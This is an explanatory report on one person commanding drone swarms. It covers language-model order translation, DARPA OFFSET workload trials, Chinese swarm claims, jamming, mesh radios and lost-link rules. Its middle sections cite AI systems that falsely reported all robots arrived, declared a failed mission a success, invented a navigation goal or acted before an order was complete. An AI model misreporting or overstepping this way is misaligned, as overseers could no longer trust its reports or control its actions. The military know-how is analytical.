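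The Pentagon has not published a list of entrants, so most of the names come from press reports. OpenAI did not submit its own bid, but at least two successful bids included its technology, according to the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI voice technology picked for Pentagon's drone swarm competition* (2026), a Bloomberg report. Applied Intuition led one of those bids, with Sierra Nevada Corporation and Noda AI as partners. SpaceX and xAI entered together, and BGR's *Google Stopped Its Campaign To Build America's Next-Gen Drone Swarms* also lists Palantir. Google dropped out after an internal ethics review, although its official reason was a lack of resources. Anthropic applied without success, according to 김's *구글, 미 국방부 드론 기술 개발 경쟁 프로그램서 자진 철회*, a Korean article based on Bloomberg's reporting.

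OpenAI's part is reportedly limited to translating commanders' spoken orders into digital instructions. Two people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that OpenAI's technology would not operate the swarm, integrate weapons or have authority over targets. Some defence officials want to restrict generative AI to translation. By contrast, The Decoder reports that SpaceX and xAI are working on the whole project.

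A model restricted to translating orders does not steer the machines, but its mistakes can still cause harm. A diagram in the Applied Intuition bid places OpenAI's software between the human operator and the machines. If the model mistranslates an order, the rest of the system may work correctly and still carry out the wrong order.

The six-month competition began early in 2026 and should have ended by about August, but it was still unfinished in November. A Pentagon statement of 19 November, covered in Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026), named no winners. According to ExecutiveGov's *DOW's Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Moves Ahead*, evaluators tested the entries live and considered whether they reduced the operator's workload and could handle different vehicles. The Pentagon plans to publish the results when the competition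 ends, so there are no public figures yet on how often the software misinterprets an order.

### How an order in words becomes a plan

Academic experiments give some idea of how such software works and fails. *Correctness Boundaries of Typed Plans for Natural-Language Robot Fleet Control* (Tuzov, Vizitei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that takes written orders for 20 simulated robots. An operator might write "Move cargo from Security to Admin", where Security and Admin are rooms. A language model answers with a short reply in words and a plan in a fixed, machine-readable format. The plan can contain only four kinds of action: moving robots to goals, assembling a formation, disbanding it and staying idle. The model can arrange these actions in sequence or in parallel.

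Ordinary software then checks that the plan is in the right format and corrects certain conflicts, such as two robots with the same destination. A separate program plans the routes, because language models had failed in earlier tests to plan collision-free routes for several robots. While the robots move, another program checks their positions against the list of tasks.

Some companies give the model a larger role. Flaherty reports in *Swarm control* that Scout AI ran a ground vehicle and several drones with a model that turns video and a written goal directly into instructions for the robots. Such a model may cope better with unexpected situations, but its instructions are harder to check than a plan built from four kinds of action.

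Software can mistranslate an order for several reasons, including ambiguity. "Watch this building from all sides" leaves unclear whether the roof counts as a side and how long to watch. If two buildings stand close together, "this" may also be unclear. A careful assistant would ask, but *MAGMA-Bench* (2026), a test of language models that control robots over long tasks, records cases in which the model began to act before the user had finished giving a rule, or when it should have asked for clarification.

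The model may also drop part of the order. If the commander adds "but stay north of the road", every later version of the plan must keep that limit. *MAGMA-Bench* found models breaking rules the user had given earlier. Ordinary software can lose part of an order too. In the system that Tuzov and colleagues built, the planning software, not the language model, once removed a robot from the group while revising a plan. It then reported that all robots had arrived, although the missing one had never left its starting point.

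Finally, the model may invent or misread information. In one experiment in *Heterogeneous Robot Collaboration in Unstructured Environments with Grounded Generative Intelligence* (2025), a model made up a navigation goal. The checking software caught the error, but the model could not produce a workable alternative and the mission ended. In another experiment, a robot reported that it had failed a task, but the model misread the report and declared the mission a success.

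### How often models get it wrong

Tuzov and colleagues gave nine model set-ups 44 test orders, five times each, and checked the resulting plans. When the models were free to choose their output format, the four hosted on remote servers had failure rates of 7 to 11%. The five that ran on a local computer, which a unit might have to rely on if its links were broken, had failure rates of 13 to 30%. Forcing a fixed format did not reliably help. It raised one local model's failure rate from 13% to 81%, while others improved slightly.

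At a failure rate of 7%, an operator giving 30 orders an hour would get about two bad plans an hour. Many would be harmless, because software can reject a plan it cannot read. Of the 259 failures on local models, 115 were unreadable or had the wrong structure. Bad plans that pass the checks are more dangerous. In one test order, the checks confirmed that the plan had the right robots and the right number of goals, but not that the goals were at the requested coordinates. The true error rate may therefore be higher than the failure rate.

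Longer and more complicated orders cause more errors. *EduSim-LLM* (2026), a teaching platform, reports that success fell as orders grew longer, to a low of 88.9%, though the scored orders appear to involve only one robot each. In *Compositional Coordination for Multi-Robot Teams with Large Language Models* (2025), robot teams completed all the basic missions, 93% of those in a middle category and 87% of the advanced ones, after the system rewrote the orders to fit a template provided by experts. Soldiers already learn set formats for many radio messages, so a template may be more realistic for them than free speech.

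Coordinating several robots over a long task is much harder for weak models than for strong ones. In *MAGMA-Bench*, a small model trained for the purpose succeeded in 67.6% of tasks with one robot but only 11.4% with several. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol succeeded in about 74% of tasks in both cases. But when an interruption required it to return to earlier work, it did so only 57% of the time.

GPT-OSS 20B, an openly available OpenAI model, completed none of the tasks with several robots. This matters for the Pentagon competition because the Los Angeles Times reported that OpenAI would provide only an open-source model. The result does not show that the entry would fail, since the newspaper did not specify which open model the companies chose, and translating one order is easier than managing a long task.

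A language model that issues commands as events unfold is poorly suited to some tasks. *Prompting Robot Teams with Natural Language* (2025) tested four robots, two scouts and two carriers, on finding objects and carrying them to set locations. A language model directing them live gave sensible search commands but failed at carrying every time because it could not synchronize the two carriers. Tasks that need close timing belong in the lower layers, where ordinary software can run many times a second.

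Translation also takes time. In simulations by Tuzov and colleagues, the language model's part of a mission averaged 10 to 51 seconds, depending on the model and mission. That delay is acceptable for a long watch over a building, but slow for an order to get out of the way.

### Rules, read-back and logs

The main defence against these errors is to check every plan against fixed rules before any machine moves. *GURU* argues for a strict division in which language models may help people express what they want, but a separate set of rules can veto any action. The rules might forbid flying outside a marked area or with the battery below a certain charge. Neither a model's confidence in its plan nor a persuasive explanation can override a veto.

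Rules work best at catching plans that are physically impossible. In the experiments with the invented navigation goal, the checks stopped every task the robots could not have carried out, but they could not tell whether a possible task was the one the commander wanted. The paper describes this as an unsolved problem. Tuzov and colleagues saw the same problem when an operator asked robots to form a column. The model instead planned a side-by-side line, the plan passed the checks, and the robots carried it out.

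Fixed rules also correct some mistakes without anyone noticing. In five of the 13 simulated missions run with a language model, the plan sent an extra robot to collect cargo that another robot was already going to collect. All five missions succeeded, two of them after a new rule removed the extra robot. Those two missions had stalled in earlier runs, and Tuzov and colleagues repeated them after adding the rule, so the perfect completion rate in their final set of runs is weak evidence of how often such a system would succeed.

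Only the commander knows what the order meant, so the commander should see the plan before the machines carry it out. Pilots similarly repeat an air traffic controller's instructions so that the controller can correct any mistakes. For drones, what the commander sees should come from the checked plan and not from the model's own summary, since the two can differ. Errors would be easier to spot on a map showing where each machine will go, with any limits drawn in, than in a paragraph of text. For example, the commander could see that the plan misses one side of a building or uses a line instead of a column.

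None of these experiments measured how many errors a read-back would catch. A read-back would also use up some of the attention that group orders save. If checking a plan takes as long as giving the order, tasking the group takes twice as long. Commanders under pressure might approve plans without checking them properly. It would make sense to require a full read-back for orders that involve weapons or new areas, and to skip it for an order to hold position.

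Logs help people find out afterwards what went wrong. AI Spectrum India's *the us defence announces 100m prize for ai orchastrator* reports that the Pentagon's requirements include detailed logs for oversight and review. Tuzov and colleagues recommend recording separately which robots the operator asked for, which ones the plan included, which ones it skipped and which ones arrived. Comparing these records would have exposed the robot left at its starting point, and software could do this during the mission. A log also needs to identify the exact software in use. Their own records did not, because all 18 of the simulations they analysed ran on code with changes that nobody had saved.

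## Trials in which one person commanded a hundred or more machines

The most detailed evidence on one person commanding about a hundred real vehicles comes from the last exercise of DARPA's OFFSET programme, held in November 2021 at Fort Campbell, a US Army base. Both teams from the previous section took part. According to Taranta and colleagues, a key question of the programme was whether one operator could control more than 150 drones.

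Earlier mass flights were smaller. Taranta and colleagues trace OFFSET to a project published in 2016, in which two people controlled 50 drones at once. Two such swarms later fought a mock air battle. By December 2019, the Raytheon BBN team was using up to 55 drones and 30 ground vehicles in an OFFSET exercise. The software and the drones have improved since the 2021 results.

### Commanding from a virtual town

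Adams and colleagues studied the Raytheon BBN team's commanders. The commander on duty worked in an upstairs room and could hear the drones take off but not see them. A virtual-reality headset showed a three-dimensional model of the training town. The design was based on the sand tables that officers use to plan battles. The commander used two handheld controllers to turn or enlarge the model, point at a building to have drones film it, or point at a vehicle to see its battery level, radio link and current task. A synthetic voice announced failures. The team had tried live video in earlier exercises but found it little use outdoors, because the images were poor and the links kept dropping.

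Most orders came from a plan the team had written beforehand. The commander signaled when to start each part, such as sending one set of vehicles to the west side of town, and added new orders as information came in. In Oregon State University's *One Person Can Supervise a Swarm of 100+ Robots, Study Finds*, Adams compares the commander to a quarterback who picks a play and makes small adjustments to it.

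In the scenario, an enemy held the town and was developing a biological weapon. The swarm had to gather clues, find a "high-value target" and secure it. The vehicles used their cameras to read printed square codes that represented fighters, civilians, explosives, medics and clues. Some codes came with a Bluetooth transmitter that could disable a vehicle until a "medic" revived it. A few well-defended targets required several vehicles to act at the same time.

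### What the sensors recorded

Two commanders took turns. Each wore a chest strap that recorded heart rate, breathing and posture, and a microphone that picked up how they spoke. A meter on the table measured noise. Every five seconds, an algorithm used these signals to estimate workload on a scale from 0 to 100, with 60 or more counting as overload. The commanders also rated their own workload, stress and fatigue about every ten minutes.

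Twelve shifts produced 12,181 usable estimates, of which 377 (3.1%, or about half an hour out of 17 hours) were in overload. Adams and colleagues report 3.2%, apparently because they divided by the number of estimates outside overload. The share varied a lot between shifts, as this selection shows. The vehicle counts include all available vehicles, not only those moving at any one moment.

| Shift | Real vehicles | Simulated vehicles | Estimates in overload |
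|---|---|---|---|
| 11 November, 15:00 | 0 | 26 | 9.5% |
| 14 November, 08:00 | 93 | up to 118 | 0.5% |
| 16 November, 10:00 | 91 | 30 | 7.7% |
| 17 November, 12:00 | 81 | up to 125 | 6.1% |
| 17 November, 14:00 | 31 | 0 | 0% |
| 18 November, 13:30 (two commanders, one measured) | 140 | 50 | 0% |

Overload did not rise steadily with the number of vehicles. The highest share of overload came from a shift with only 26 simulated vehicles, held in a hotel conference room while the team sheltered from rain. The commanders, missions and weather also changed between shifts, so the table cannot isolate the effect of vehicle numbers.

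The overall 3.1% also includes some easy conditions. About a sixth of the estimates come from the hotel, where no real vehicle moved. On the three measured shifts with 81 to 93 real vehicles, the share in overload was 4.2%. Even then, the real and simulated vehicles were not always in use together. On 17 November, radio trouble kept the real ones idle while the 125 simulated ones ran.

### Visitors' day

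On 16 November, a large group of invited guests watched. The team wanted to send out every working vehicle at once, and set up 81 drones and 10 ground vehicles in the launch area. At 10:00 the commander loaded a plan containing eight group orders and within seconds launched a volley of vehicles.

Many vehicles got stuck almost immediately because so many set off together. The commander would normally wait while a blocked vehicle tried to find another route by itself, but with guests watching, the commander stepped in early. The commander could send a "Nudge" order, which makes a drone climb a set distance and plan a new route. The commander could also stop a vehicle and give it a new destination, or send it back to the launch area. Preparing these orders, and others to launch more vehicles, pushed the commander's estimated workload into overload within the first five minutes.

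The estimate peaked at 70 at 10:07. By then the hostile codes had disabled many vehicles, and drones were flying back to the launch area. The commander was trying to work out which drones in that area were still blocked, and whether the returning ones had finished their tasks or been disabled.

At about 10:15, a staff member walked through the launch area with a Bluetooth device to revive the disabled drones, while others changed batteries. The commander prepared the next orders and issued 14 of them between 10:19 and 10:20, which caused new blockages. Between 10:23 and 10:25, the estimate stayed in overload for 2 minutes 10 seconds. Just before 10:35, when most of the guests left, the commander issued one order meant for almost 60 vehicles.

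In those 35 minutes, 74 of the 91 real vehicles set off at least once, and 16.2% of the workload estimates were in overload, compared with 4.7% after the guests left. But the longest overload of the day began after they left, at 10:43, and lasted 3 minutes and 35 seconds. The commander was again trying to find out how many vehicles were still active, how many were disabled and which drones needed batteries. FleetScape's pilots had lost track of the same kind of information with far fewer drones.

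Stress probably accounted for some of the measured overload. The commander rated their stress at 7 out of 7 shortly before the shift and 6 at its start. Stress raises the heart and breathing rates, which the algorithm uses to estimate physical effort. At 10:43 it estimated physical effort at above 60, although the commander was not moving nearly enough to justify that. The commander rated their overall workload at the time at the equivalent of 39 out of 100, while the algorithm's estimate was 61. But the commander's ratings may have been too low, since they stayed modest even during the busiest half-hour.

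### When the system failed

The longest overload of the exercise came the next day and lasted 4 minutes and 15 seconds, although no swarm was in the air. The mobile phone network that linked the vehicles kept failing, and after each network restart the team had to restart every vehicle. The commander was trying to give orders to simulated vehicles while the system malfunctioned.

The team launched real vehicles at 13:31, on a day with gusts of up to 28 miles an hour. For several minutes the headset did not show their positions. Drones of an older model began to fall, most likely because the wind tilted them beyond their limits. Colleagues urged the commander to recall the rest, but the commander could not issue the orders until the position data returned. The other commander said that on a different occasion the positions on the display were at least half a minute old.

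Group orders save effort only when the software can choose the right machines. Both commanders said their workload rose when they had to choose vehicles one by one, and one felt "red lined" when the software could not be trusted to make the choice. On one shift the software mixed real and simulated drones, so the commander had to pick out only the simulated ones from the launch area. Starting a real drone by mistake could have injured the safety staff.

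A newer experiment also suggests that people feel the most strain when plans fail. In *Melding LLM and temporal logic for reliable human-swarm collaboration in complex scenarios* (2026), volunteers directed a group of robots through a language model while sensors recorded the volunteers' heart rate and skin response. Both measures stayed fairly stable when the robots could carry out a task immediately, but rose when something the robots needed was missing and the volunteer had to send them to look for an alternative. A supervisor's workload may therefore depend more on how often plans fail than on the number of machines, although a larger group will usually have more failures.

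### How much one person really did

Adams and colleagues answer "Yes!" to the question in their title, whether one person can supervise a swarm of 100 different robots. That answer is fair for the trials they describe. On visitors' day, the commander used 103 different vehicles after the team had added 30 simulated ones, but they were not all moving at the same time because vehicles kept returning for batteries or stopping after a hostile code had disabled them.

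The largest swarm had two commanders. On 18 November, the team placed 140 real vehicles in the launch area and later added 50 simulated ones. One commander took the west side of the team's area and the other the east. Together they used 110 of the 190 vehicles. The sensors monitored only one commander, who never reached overload and said that sharing the job made it easier. The other reported a higher workload, partly from having to explain actions that might conflict with the first commander's. The radio network failed again that day. When the second commander tried to send five drones against a target that required several at once, only one took off.

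Oregon State University gives a higher figure, "up to 250 autonomous vehicles simultaneously", but the largest total the study recorded in the final exercise was 190, including simulated vehicles. The team had about 250 simulated vehicles over the whole programme, which may explain the difference.

The commander also had help from a team. One member decided which parts of the plan to start and which orders to give, and the commander confirmed these choices by voice. Someone else ran the central software, others monitored safety, and an experimenter relayed radio messages. Staff also changed the drones' batteries, which lasted 10 to 20 minutes, so keeping 80 drones in the air continuously would take 240 to 480 changes an hour. The trials therefore show that one person can issue the orders for a large group when a team helps to run it.

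The two commanders had helped build the system, had been on the project since 2017 and spent three to eight hours a week using the interface, so the results don't show how well a soldier would do after a few weeks of training.

The printed codes removed one of the hardest parts of a real mission, identifying what the cameras see. Once a camera had read a code, the software looked it up in a table and showed the commander the right symbol, so nobody had to decide from a blurred image whether a man was carrying a rifle or a shovel. Adams and colleagues acknowledge that less reliable recognition could raise the commander's workload. The codes could disable vehicles, but no thinking enemy hid from the swarm, shot at it or jammed its radio.

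The workload estimates also have gaps. The headset had no eye tracker, so Adams and colleagues filled in visual workload with a fixed average from a model of someone supervising a single large drone, even though they expect vision to be one of the main sources of workload in this job. A fixed average cannot show when a commander has too much to look at, which might be when they miss something. The noise meter also kept breaking down. On the five shifts when it worked, it delivered only 22% of the readings, and Adams and colleagues replaced the rest with random values based on those readings.

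The algorithm was trained on a laboratory task in which people supervised one simulated aircraft. Its overload threshold also comes from that earlier work, and swarm commanders are not known to start making mistakes at that point. Adams and colleagues report that the missions succeeded, but their results measure workload, not how many targets the swarm found or missed, so an estimate of 55 does not prove that a commander was making good decisions.

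### The second team's 174 vehicles

An operator on Northrop Grumman's team commanded more machines at the same exercise, controlling 84 aircraft and 90 ground vehicles at once with a laptop and a mouse. The team had brought 274 vehicles and kept the rest in reserve, because collisions, faulty sensors and wear steadily took machines out of action. Missions lasted up to three and a half hours.

The operator needed only nine tactics and 14 shapes drawn on the map to start one mission. The operator first marked trees missing from the digital map, so that vehicles would go around them. Three fixed-wing aircraft then scanned the town from above. A minute later, quadcopters began to search three areas, and after another minute ground vehicles drove along two set routes to the north. In a run with 100 vehicles, the swarm detected 600 of the printed codes in about 20 minutes.

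Searching a town suits this kind of control because the operator can occupy many drones by drawing one area. The later phases were much harder. The ground vehicles could not judge their positions precisely enough to enter buildings, so the team mostly took part in the reconnaissance phase. One person had 174 vehicles available, but when hardware failed or the automation was inadequate, that operator could not create new tasks and vehicles were left idle.

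The operator also worked with a commander who made the plan, an engineer who monitored the network and the vehicles, and an operations officer who directed eight or nine field staff. Including the operator, there were 12 or 13 people for 174 vehicles, or about 14 vehicles per person, not counting a network specialist from the radio supplier. Taranta and colleagues say they gave each role about as much responsibility as one person could handle without overload, which implies that the operator could not also have done the other jobs.

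Better equipment could replace some of the field staff. At Fort Campbell, the team also tested a trailer that stores and charges drones and moves them to two launch pads on its roof. It completed the full cycle, but the pads would become congested if many drones had to take off together. The trailer therefore suits a small, steady patrol better than a mass launch.

The Northrop Grumman team did not measure its operator's workload. Taranta and colleagues say the operator stayed sufficiently aware of the situation, but they report no test of this and recommend a full user study in simulation once better tactics are ready. Their operator, like the Raytheon BBN commanders, was an expert in the system. The trial is good evidence that the software and radio network could handle 174 vehicles, but weaker evidence that one person could manage them.

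Newer studies, such as FleetScape and the one by Hunt and colleagues, have measured people more carefully, but with no more than 24 simulated drones. The Pentagon's orchestrator competition may eventually provide figures for real vehicles.

### Claims from China

More recent claims from China are larger. On 20 January 2026, the state broadcaster CCTV reported on a test by the military's National University of Defense Technology. According to Morris, Gao and Cheng (2026) in *PLA Watch*, a newsletter on the Chinese armed forces, CCTV said that a single soldier could control more than 200 drones. Software divides the tasks among the drones and switches them between reconnaissance, diversion and attack. DroneXL (2026) went further and described footage of one operator directing 200 fixed-wing drones launched from several vehicles. CCTV's "could" may describe what the system is designed to do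 rather than what happened in the test.

Two months later, CCTV showed a system called Atlas, which consists of a launch vehicle, a command vehicle and a support vehicle. According to CCTV's *China-Drone Swarm Operations System* (2026), each launch vehicle carries 48 fixed-wing drones and releases one every three seconds, so emptying it takes almost two and a half minutes. One operator can control up to 96 drones, or two full launch vehicles. The drones share information and adjust their positions to avoid collisions.

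In the test, the operators set up three similar-looking targets on a range. The system picked out the one representing a command vehicle and launched drones, which hit it. The clip lasts 79 seconds and ends with an animation of the swarm. CCTV gives a maximum of 96 drones but does not say how many flew in the test, how often the system had picked the wrong target in earlier attempts, or what the operator had to do. Flying in formation over an open range is easier in some ways than searching a town full of walls and power lines, as the OFFSET drones did.

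Engineers at the China Electronics Technology Group Corporation (CETC), which makes Atlas, also claim that the drones can finish a mission together without a signal. Foreign Policy Research Institute's *China's Civil-Military Drone Fusion* (2026) finds the company's claims somewhat more credible because Chinese civilian firms report advances in similar technology, but those reports are also claims, so they are fairly weak support. Even if the engineers are right, drones that continue without a signal are no longer under one person's control, because the operator can't redirect them or call off an attack.

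SlashGear's *China's New Drone Swarm System Allegedly Controls Over 90 Aircraft* notes that all public information about Atlas comes from Chinese state media and state-linked experts, and that no outsider has verified it. The 200-drone claim also comes from state television, so the same caution applies. These reports are evidence of what China is trying to build, but they contain no workload measurements, failure rates or staff numbers to compare with the OFFSET results.

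CETC's research institute wrote in September 2026 that hundreds of drones flying together may look impressive without being effective in combat, according to the Global Times article *Drone swarm tech valued by both defense and civilian sectors* (Liang, 2026). The institute would judge a swarm by qualities such as its ability to survive, assess the situation, plan and carry out the mission, rather than by its size. It described China as moving from isolated experiments and small demonstrations towards large-scale use.

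An upgraded version of another Chinese system, Hongshan, is due to appear at an airshow in Zhuhai from 7 to 13 December 2026. The original, shown in 2024, coordinated flights by groups of drones. Liang (2026) reports in *Upgraded China-made autonomous mission management system to debut at Airshow China 2026* that the new version is also meant to direct ground vehicles and boats and to counter enemy drones.

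## Radio links and navigation under jamming

A supervisor can command 100 machines only while messages get through. Orders go out over the radio link, while positions, video and requests for approval come back. An enemy who blocks the link can stop the supervisor from seeing, steering or recalling any of the machines without shooting one down. Links are fragile even without an enemy, and the Raytheon BBN swarm's network failed repeatedly at Fort Campbell although nobody was jamming it.

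### How jamming cuts a link

A jammer transmits noise on the frequency that a receiver uses. It works if the noise is strong enough at the receiver to hide the real signal. In open air, radio power falls with the square of the distance. If a drone is 10 km from its operator and 1 km from a jammer of equal power, the noise reaches it 100 times stronger than the operator's commands. An attacking drone usually flies away from its operator and towards the enemy's jammers, so its link is weakest near the target, where the operator needs it most.

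CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* describes portable Russian jammers that protect valuable equipment within a radius of 200 to 300 metres, and larger ones that cover much wider areas. Ukraine's own jamming also frequently disrupts Ukrainian drones.

A jammer near the target may block only one direction of the link. It drowns out commands reaching the drone, but the drone's video goes to a receiver many kilometres away, where the jamming is weaker. An operator could then see the drone approaching the wrong target but be unable to stop it.

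Changing frequency makes a radio harder to jam. If it switches unpredictably among ten channels, the jammer has to cover all ten and can put only a tenth of its power on each. Skydio, an American manufacturer, told CSIS that its older X2 drone used fixed frequencies and struggled against Russian jamming.

### Base station or mesh network

The Raytheon BBN team connected its vehicles through a central base station. *Congestion Analysis for the DARPA OFFSET CCAST Swarm* (Brown and Adams, 2023) explains that each drone reports its position to the base station, where the dispatcher relays it to the other drones and the supervisor's display. The message takes this route even if two drones are ten metres apart, so lost links raised the risk of collisions. The network can lose one drone and keep its other links, but if it loses the base station, every vehicle is cut off.

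Northrop Grumman's team chose a mesh network, in which a message can take several routes:

1. Drone A, behind a building, cannot reach the control station, so it sends its report to drone B above the rooftops.
2. B's radio passes the report to drone C, which is closer to the station.
3. C delivers it, and orders for A travel back through the network.
4. If B crashes, A's radio looks for another neighbour with a route to the station.

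The last step works only if such a neighbour exists. If B was the only connection between two parts of the group, losing it splits the network. In an earlier OFFSET exercise, a partner company's software placed some ground robots as relays so that others could stay in contact from deep inside large buildings.

Shorter links are also harder to jam. In the example of the drone 10 km from its operator, a relay 1 km away would deliver a signal 100 times stronger than the operator's. To jam it, the jammer would need to use 100 times the power or move ten times closer. In the Kyiv Independent's *'Very difficult to defeat'*, Michael Bohnert, a researcher at RAND, says that spreading the relays out extends the network's range but makes it easier to jam.

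Each hop from one radio to the next adds delay and reduces how much data the network can carry. If four hops share one frequency and all the radios are within range of one another, only one can transmit at a time, so the chain carries at most a quarter as much data as a single link. A Chinese-made radio found on Russian drones can support up to 63 hops, according to an executive quoted by the Kyiv Independent, but live video would work only over far fewer. Some of these radios cost over $8,000, more than ten times the price of the $700 piloted night drone with auto-capture.

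Russia turned to mesh radios after SpaceX blocked its unauthorised Starlink terminals in February 2026. In September, Russian forces released footage of a remotely steered Geran-5 drone hitting a business centre in Kyiv despite the city's jammers. Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to Ukraine's president, said a second drone had relayed the signal while circling almost 3 km up. The strike is good evidence that a relay can keep a link open over a defended city, but it involved only one relay and one attacking drone.

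Even with a mesh, other parts of the system can remain centralised. On Northrop Grumman's team, the operator's orders depended on one program that ran the tactics. Taranta and colleagues acknowledge that nobody could command the swarm if that program failed, and they planned to run copies of it on the vehicles.

### Why traffic grows faster than the group

If every machine reports separately to every other, ten machines need 90 message paths (10 × 9). A hundred machines need 9,900 (100 × 99), so making the group ten times larger increases the traffic 110 times.

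Radios that share a channel have to take turns, so waiting soon becomes a problem as machines are added. The table assumes that every machine can hear every other and that one transmission takes a thousandth of a second, a figure chosen for illustration.

| Machines | Separate messages | Time to send them | Group messages | Time to send them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90 | 0.09 seconds | 10 | 0.01 seconds |
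| 32 | 992 | 0.99 seconds | 32 | 0.03 seconds |
| 100 | 9,900 | 9.9 seconds | 100 | 0.1 seconds |

If each machine reports once a second in separate messages, 32 machines fill the channel. Northrop Grumman's first mesh network also became unusable at a few tens of machines, although the causes were more complicated. The standard messaging software generated a lot of traffic just to discover which machines were present. When many radios transmitted at once, messages got lost, and resending them made the congestion worse.

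The team solved this by addressing one message to a whole group instead of sending more than 200 copies. But if 100 machines each sent a report and the other 99 confirmed it, the confirmations would bring traffic back to 9,900 messages. The team therefore numbered important messages in sequence, and a machine requested a repeat only when a number was missing. The software did not resend less important messages that were lost.

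Group messages do not remove the limit. If four relays have to repeat each report, 100 machines make 500 transmissions a second, which take up half the available airtime. Video needs much more capacity than position reports. A hundred reports of 100 bytes each total 80 kilobits a second, while a single modest video stream might need 2,000. A supervisor of 100 drones can therefore see where all of them are but watch live video from only a few.

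### Finding a position without satellites

Signals from navigation satellites are very weak when they reach the ground, so even a small jammer can drown them out. An enemy can also "spoof" them by transmitting false signals that make a drone calculate the wrong position.

Inertial sensors need no outside signal. They measure acceleration and rotation, and software uses these measurements to calculate speed and then position. Small errors build up quickly because the software adds each one to the last. A constant error in measured acceleration produces a position error equal to half the acceleration error times the square of the elapsed time. With an error of 0.01 metres per second squared, about a thousandth of gravity, the drone is 18 metres off after one minute, 450 metres after five and 1.8 km after ten.

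A camera can slow this drift. In visual odometry, software tracks features on the ground from one image to the next and works out how far the drone has moved. The error then grows mainly with distance. An error of 2% would put a drone 200 metres off after 10 km. The method is harder at greater heights, because the camera captures fewer usable details on the ground. Skydio's system originally worked only below 30 metres, but CSIS reports that the company has raised the limit to 300 metres.

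The Ukrainian company ZIR tested optical navigation on a three-mile flight that returned to its starting point without satellite navigation. But a return flight can hide some errors, because a drone that underestimates every distance by 2% does so in both directions and may still arrive home.

Matching camera images to a stored map can correct the accumulated error, because it gives the drone's actual location. It works poorly over water, in fog, or where snow or shelling has changed the landscape. A false match can move the calculated position a long way in one step, so the software should compare each match with the inertial and camera estimates before accepting it.

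Drones in a group can measure the distances between them by timing radio signals. A timing error of ten billionths of a second changes the measured distance by 3 metres. The distances can be used to work out the group's shape but not its location, because they stay the same if every drone drifts 200 metres east. Some of the drones therefore need reliable positions from another source, such as map matching, so that the rest can work out theirs. The method also fails if jamming blocks the signals between drones.

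Position errors matter more in a group because the drones have to avoid one another. Brown and Adams report satellite positioning errors of up to 5 metres even without jamming, so staff kept vehicles 5 metres apart in the launch area. If two drones can each be 50 metres off, they may be 100 metres closer than their software calculates. Without satellite positioning, a group therefore has to spread out, fly at different heights or use sensors that detect nearby drones. An error in a drone's own position may also cause it to report a target at the wrong building.

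### Fibre-optic control

Instead of using radio, some drones receive commands and send video as pulses of light through a thin glass fibre that they unwind as they fly. A radio jammer cannot affect these pulses, and the drone gives off no control signal for an enemy to detect. Pilots therefore avoid the "cat-and-mouse game" over radio frequencies described in *Of fiber-optics and FPVs* (Gosselin-Malo, 2025). However, the spool adds weight, and the fibre can snag or break.

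Fibre suits one pilot attacking one target, because the pilot can keep control until impact. It is awkward for a group because twenty drones need 20 fibres, and when two drones swap places, their fibres cross and may tangle or catch in a propeller. Software could still coordinate the drones through a computer on the ground, but the fibres would restrict the movements that make a swarm useful, such as exchanging tasks or sending replacements along the same route. A secure link also does not give the supervisor more attention to divide among the drones.

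### What machines do when the link fails

The software first has to detect that the link has failed. Northrop Grumman's control station treated a vehicle as out of contact after seven seconds without a status message. A drone flying at 15 metres per second covers 105 metres in that time. The drone's next action depends on instructions it received before losing contact.

Returning home is the most cautious response. It saves a drone that can still navigate, and no drone attacks anyone without a supervisor watching. But the mission stops, and jamming an entire group could send dozens of drones back at once. Brown and Adams studied this kind of congestion over a launch area, where blocked aircraft have to hover and use up their batteries. A drone could also retreat only until it regains the signal, which would save time if the jammed area is small.

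Waiting keeps the drone near its task and leaves the next decision to the supervisor. Fixed-wing drones can circle for a long time, but small quadcopters cannot. A hovering drone is also easy to shoot, and the enemy can keep jamming until the drone's battery runs low.

A jammed drone has much greater military value if it can continue to a target that a person has already approved. With auto-capture, the operator can lock on to the target from outside the jammed area. CSIS estimates that such automatic guidance raises the success rate from about 10–20% to 70–80%. The estimate is based on interviews with Ukrainian officials, soldiers and manufacturers rather than a controlled trial, but the mechanism is plausible because jamming is often strongest near the target.

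With this option, a person still decides whether to attack but can't cancel the attack once the drone loses contact. At 20 metres per second, a drone crosses the last 300 metres in 15 seconds. If it locks on from a kilometre away, as ZIR's system can, it may fly for 50 seconds without contact. The longer the gap between approval and impact, the more likely it is that the situation at the target will change, for example because a civilian walks up to the vehicle or its crew surrenders.

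A drone that searches for a new target can keep fighting through prolonged jamming. Russia's V2U comes closest to doing this. The military argument for such weapons, published in War on the Rocks, is that US forces may have to fight in the Indo-Pacific without reliable communications. But a person approves only the search area and the type of target, and software decides whom or what to attack.

US policy limits this option without banning it. The US Department of Defense's 2023 directive requires weapons to complete an attack within the time and area that the commander intended. A weapon that cannot do so must stop or get further input from an operator, so it must stop if jamming has cut off the operator. The department's 2012 policy was more explicit about semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed systems. It said that, after losing communications, these weapons must not attack anything an operator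 had not already selected.

Commanders cannot have both full control of their drones and full resistance to jamming. If drones stop whenever they lose contact, the enemy can stop an attack by jamming it, but if they carry on, the supervisor cannot call them back. Northrop Grumman kept a separate emergency channel that could make all aircraft land and disarm, but it used the same 2.4 GHz band as the main network, so a jammer covering that band could block both.

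A mesh network can make the loss of control less obvious, because jamming may cut off the supervisor while the drones can still communicate with one another. They could then continue to divide up tasks unsupervised, including attacks if their instructions allow it. Drones therefore need separate rules for losing contact with their neighbours and losing contact with the supervisor.

### Tests under jamming

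Companies and armed forces have tested some of these ideas but have published few results. In June 2026, the American company Shield AI flew its V-BAT drone in Oklahoma as a relay for faster Hornet attack drones. When jamming blocked the direct signal from the ground, the V-BAT passed on updated tasks and coordinates, according to RBC-Ukraine's *ИИ впервые управлял боевыми дронами в системе роя*. Shield AI's software also reassigned targets among the drones without human intervention. This account comes from the company and doesn't include the number of drones or the strength of the jamming.

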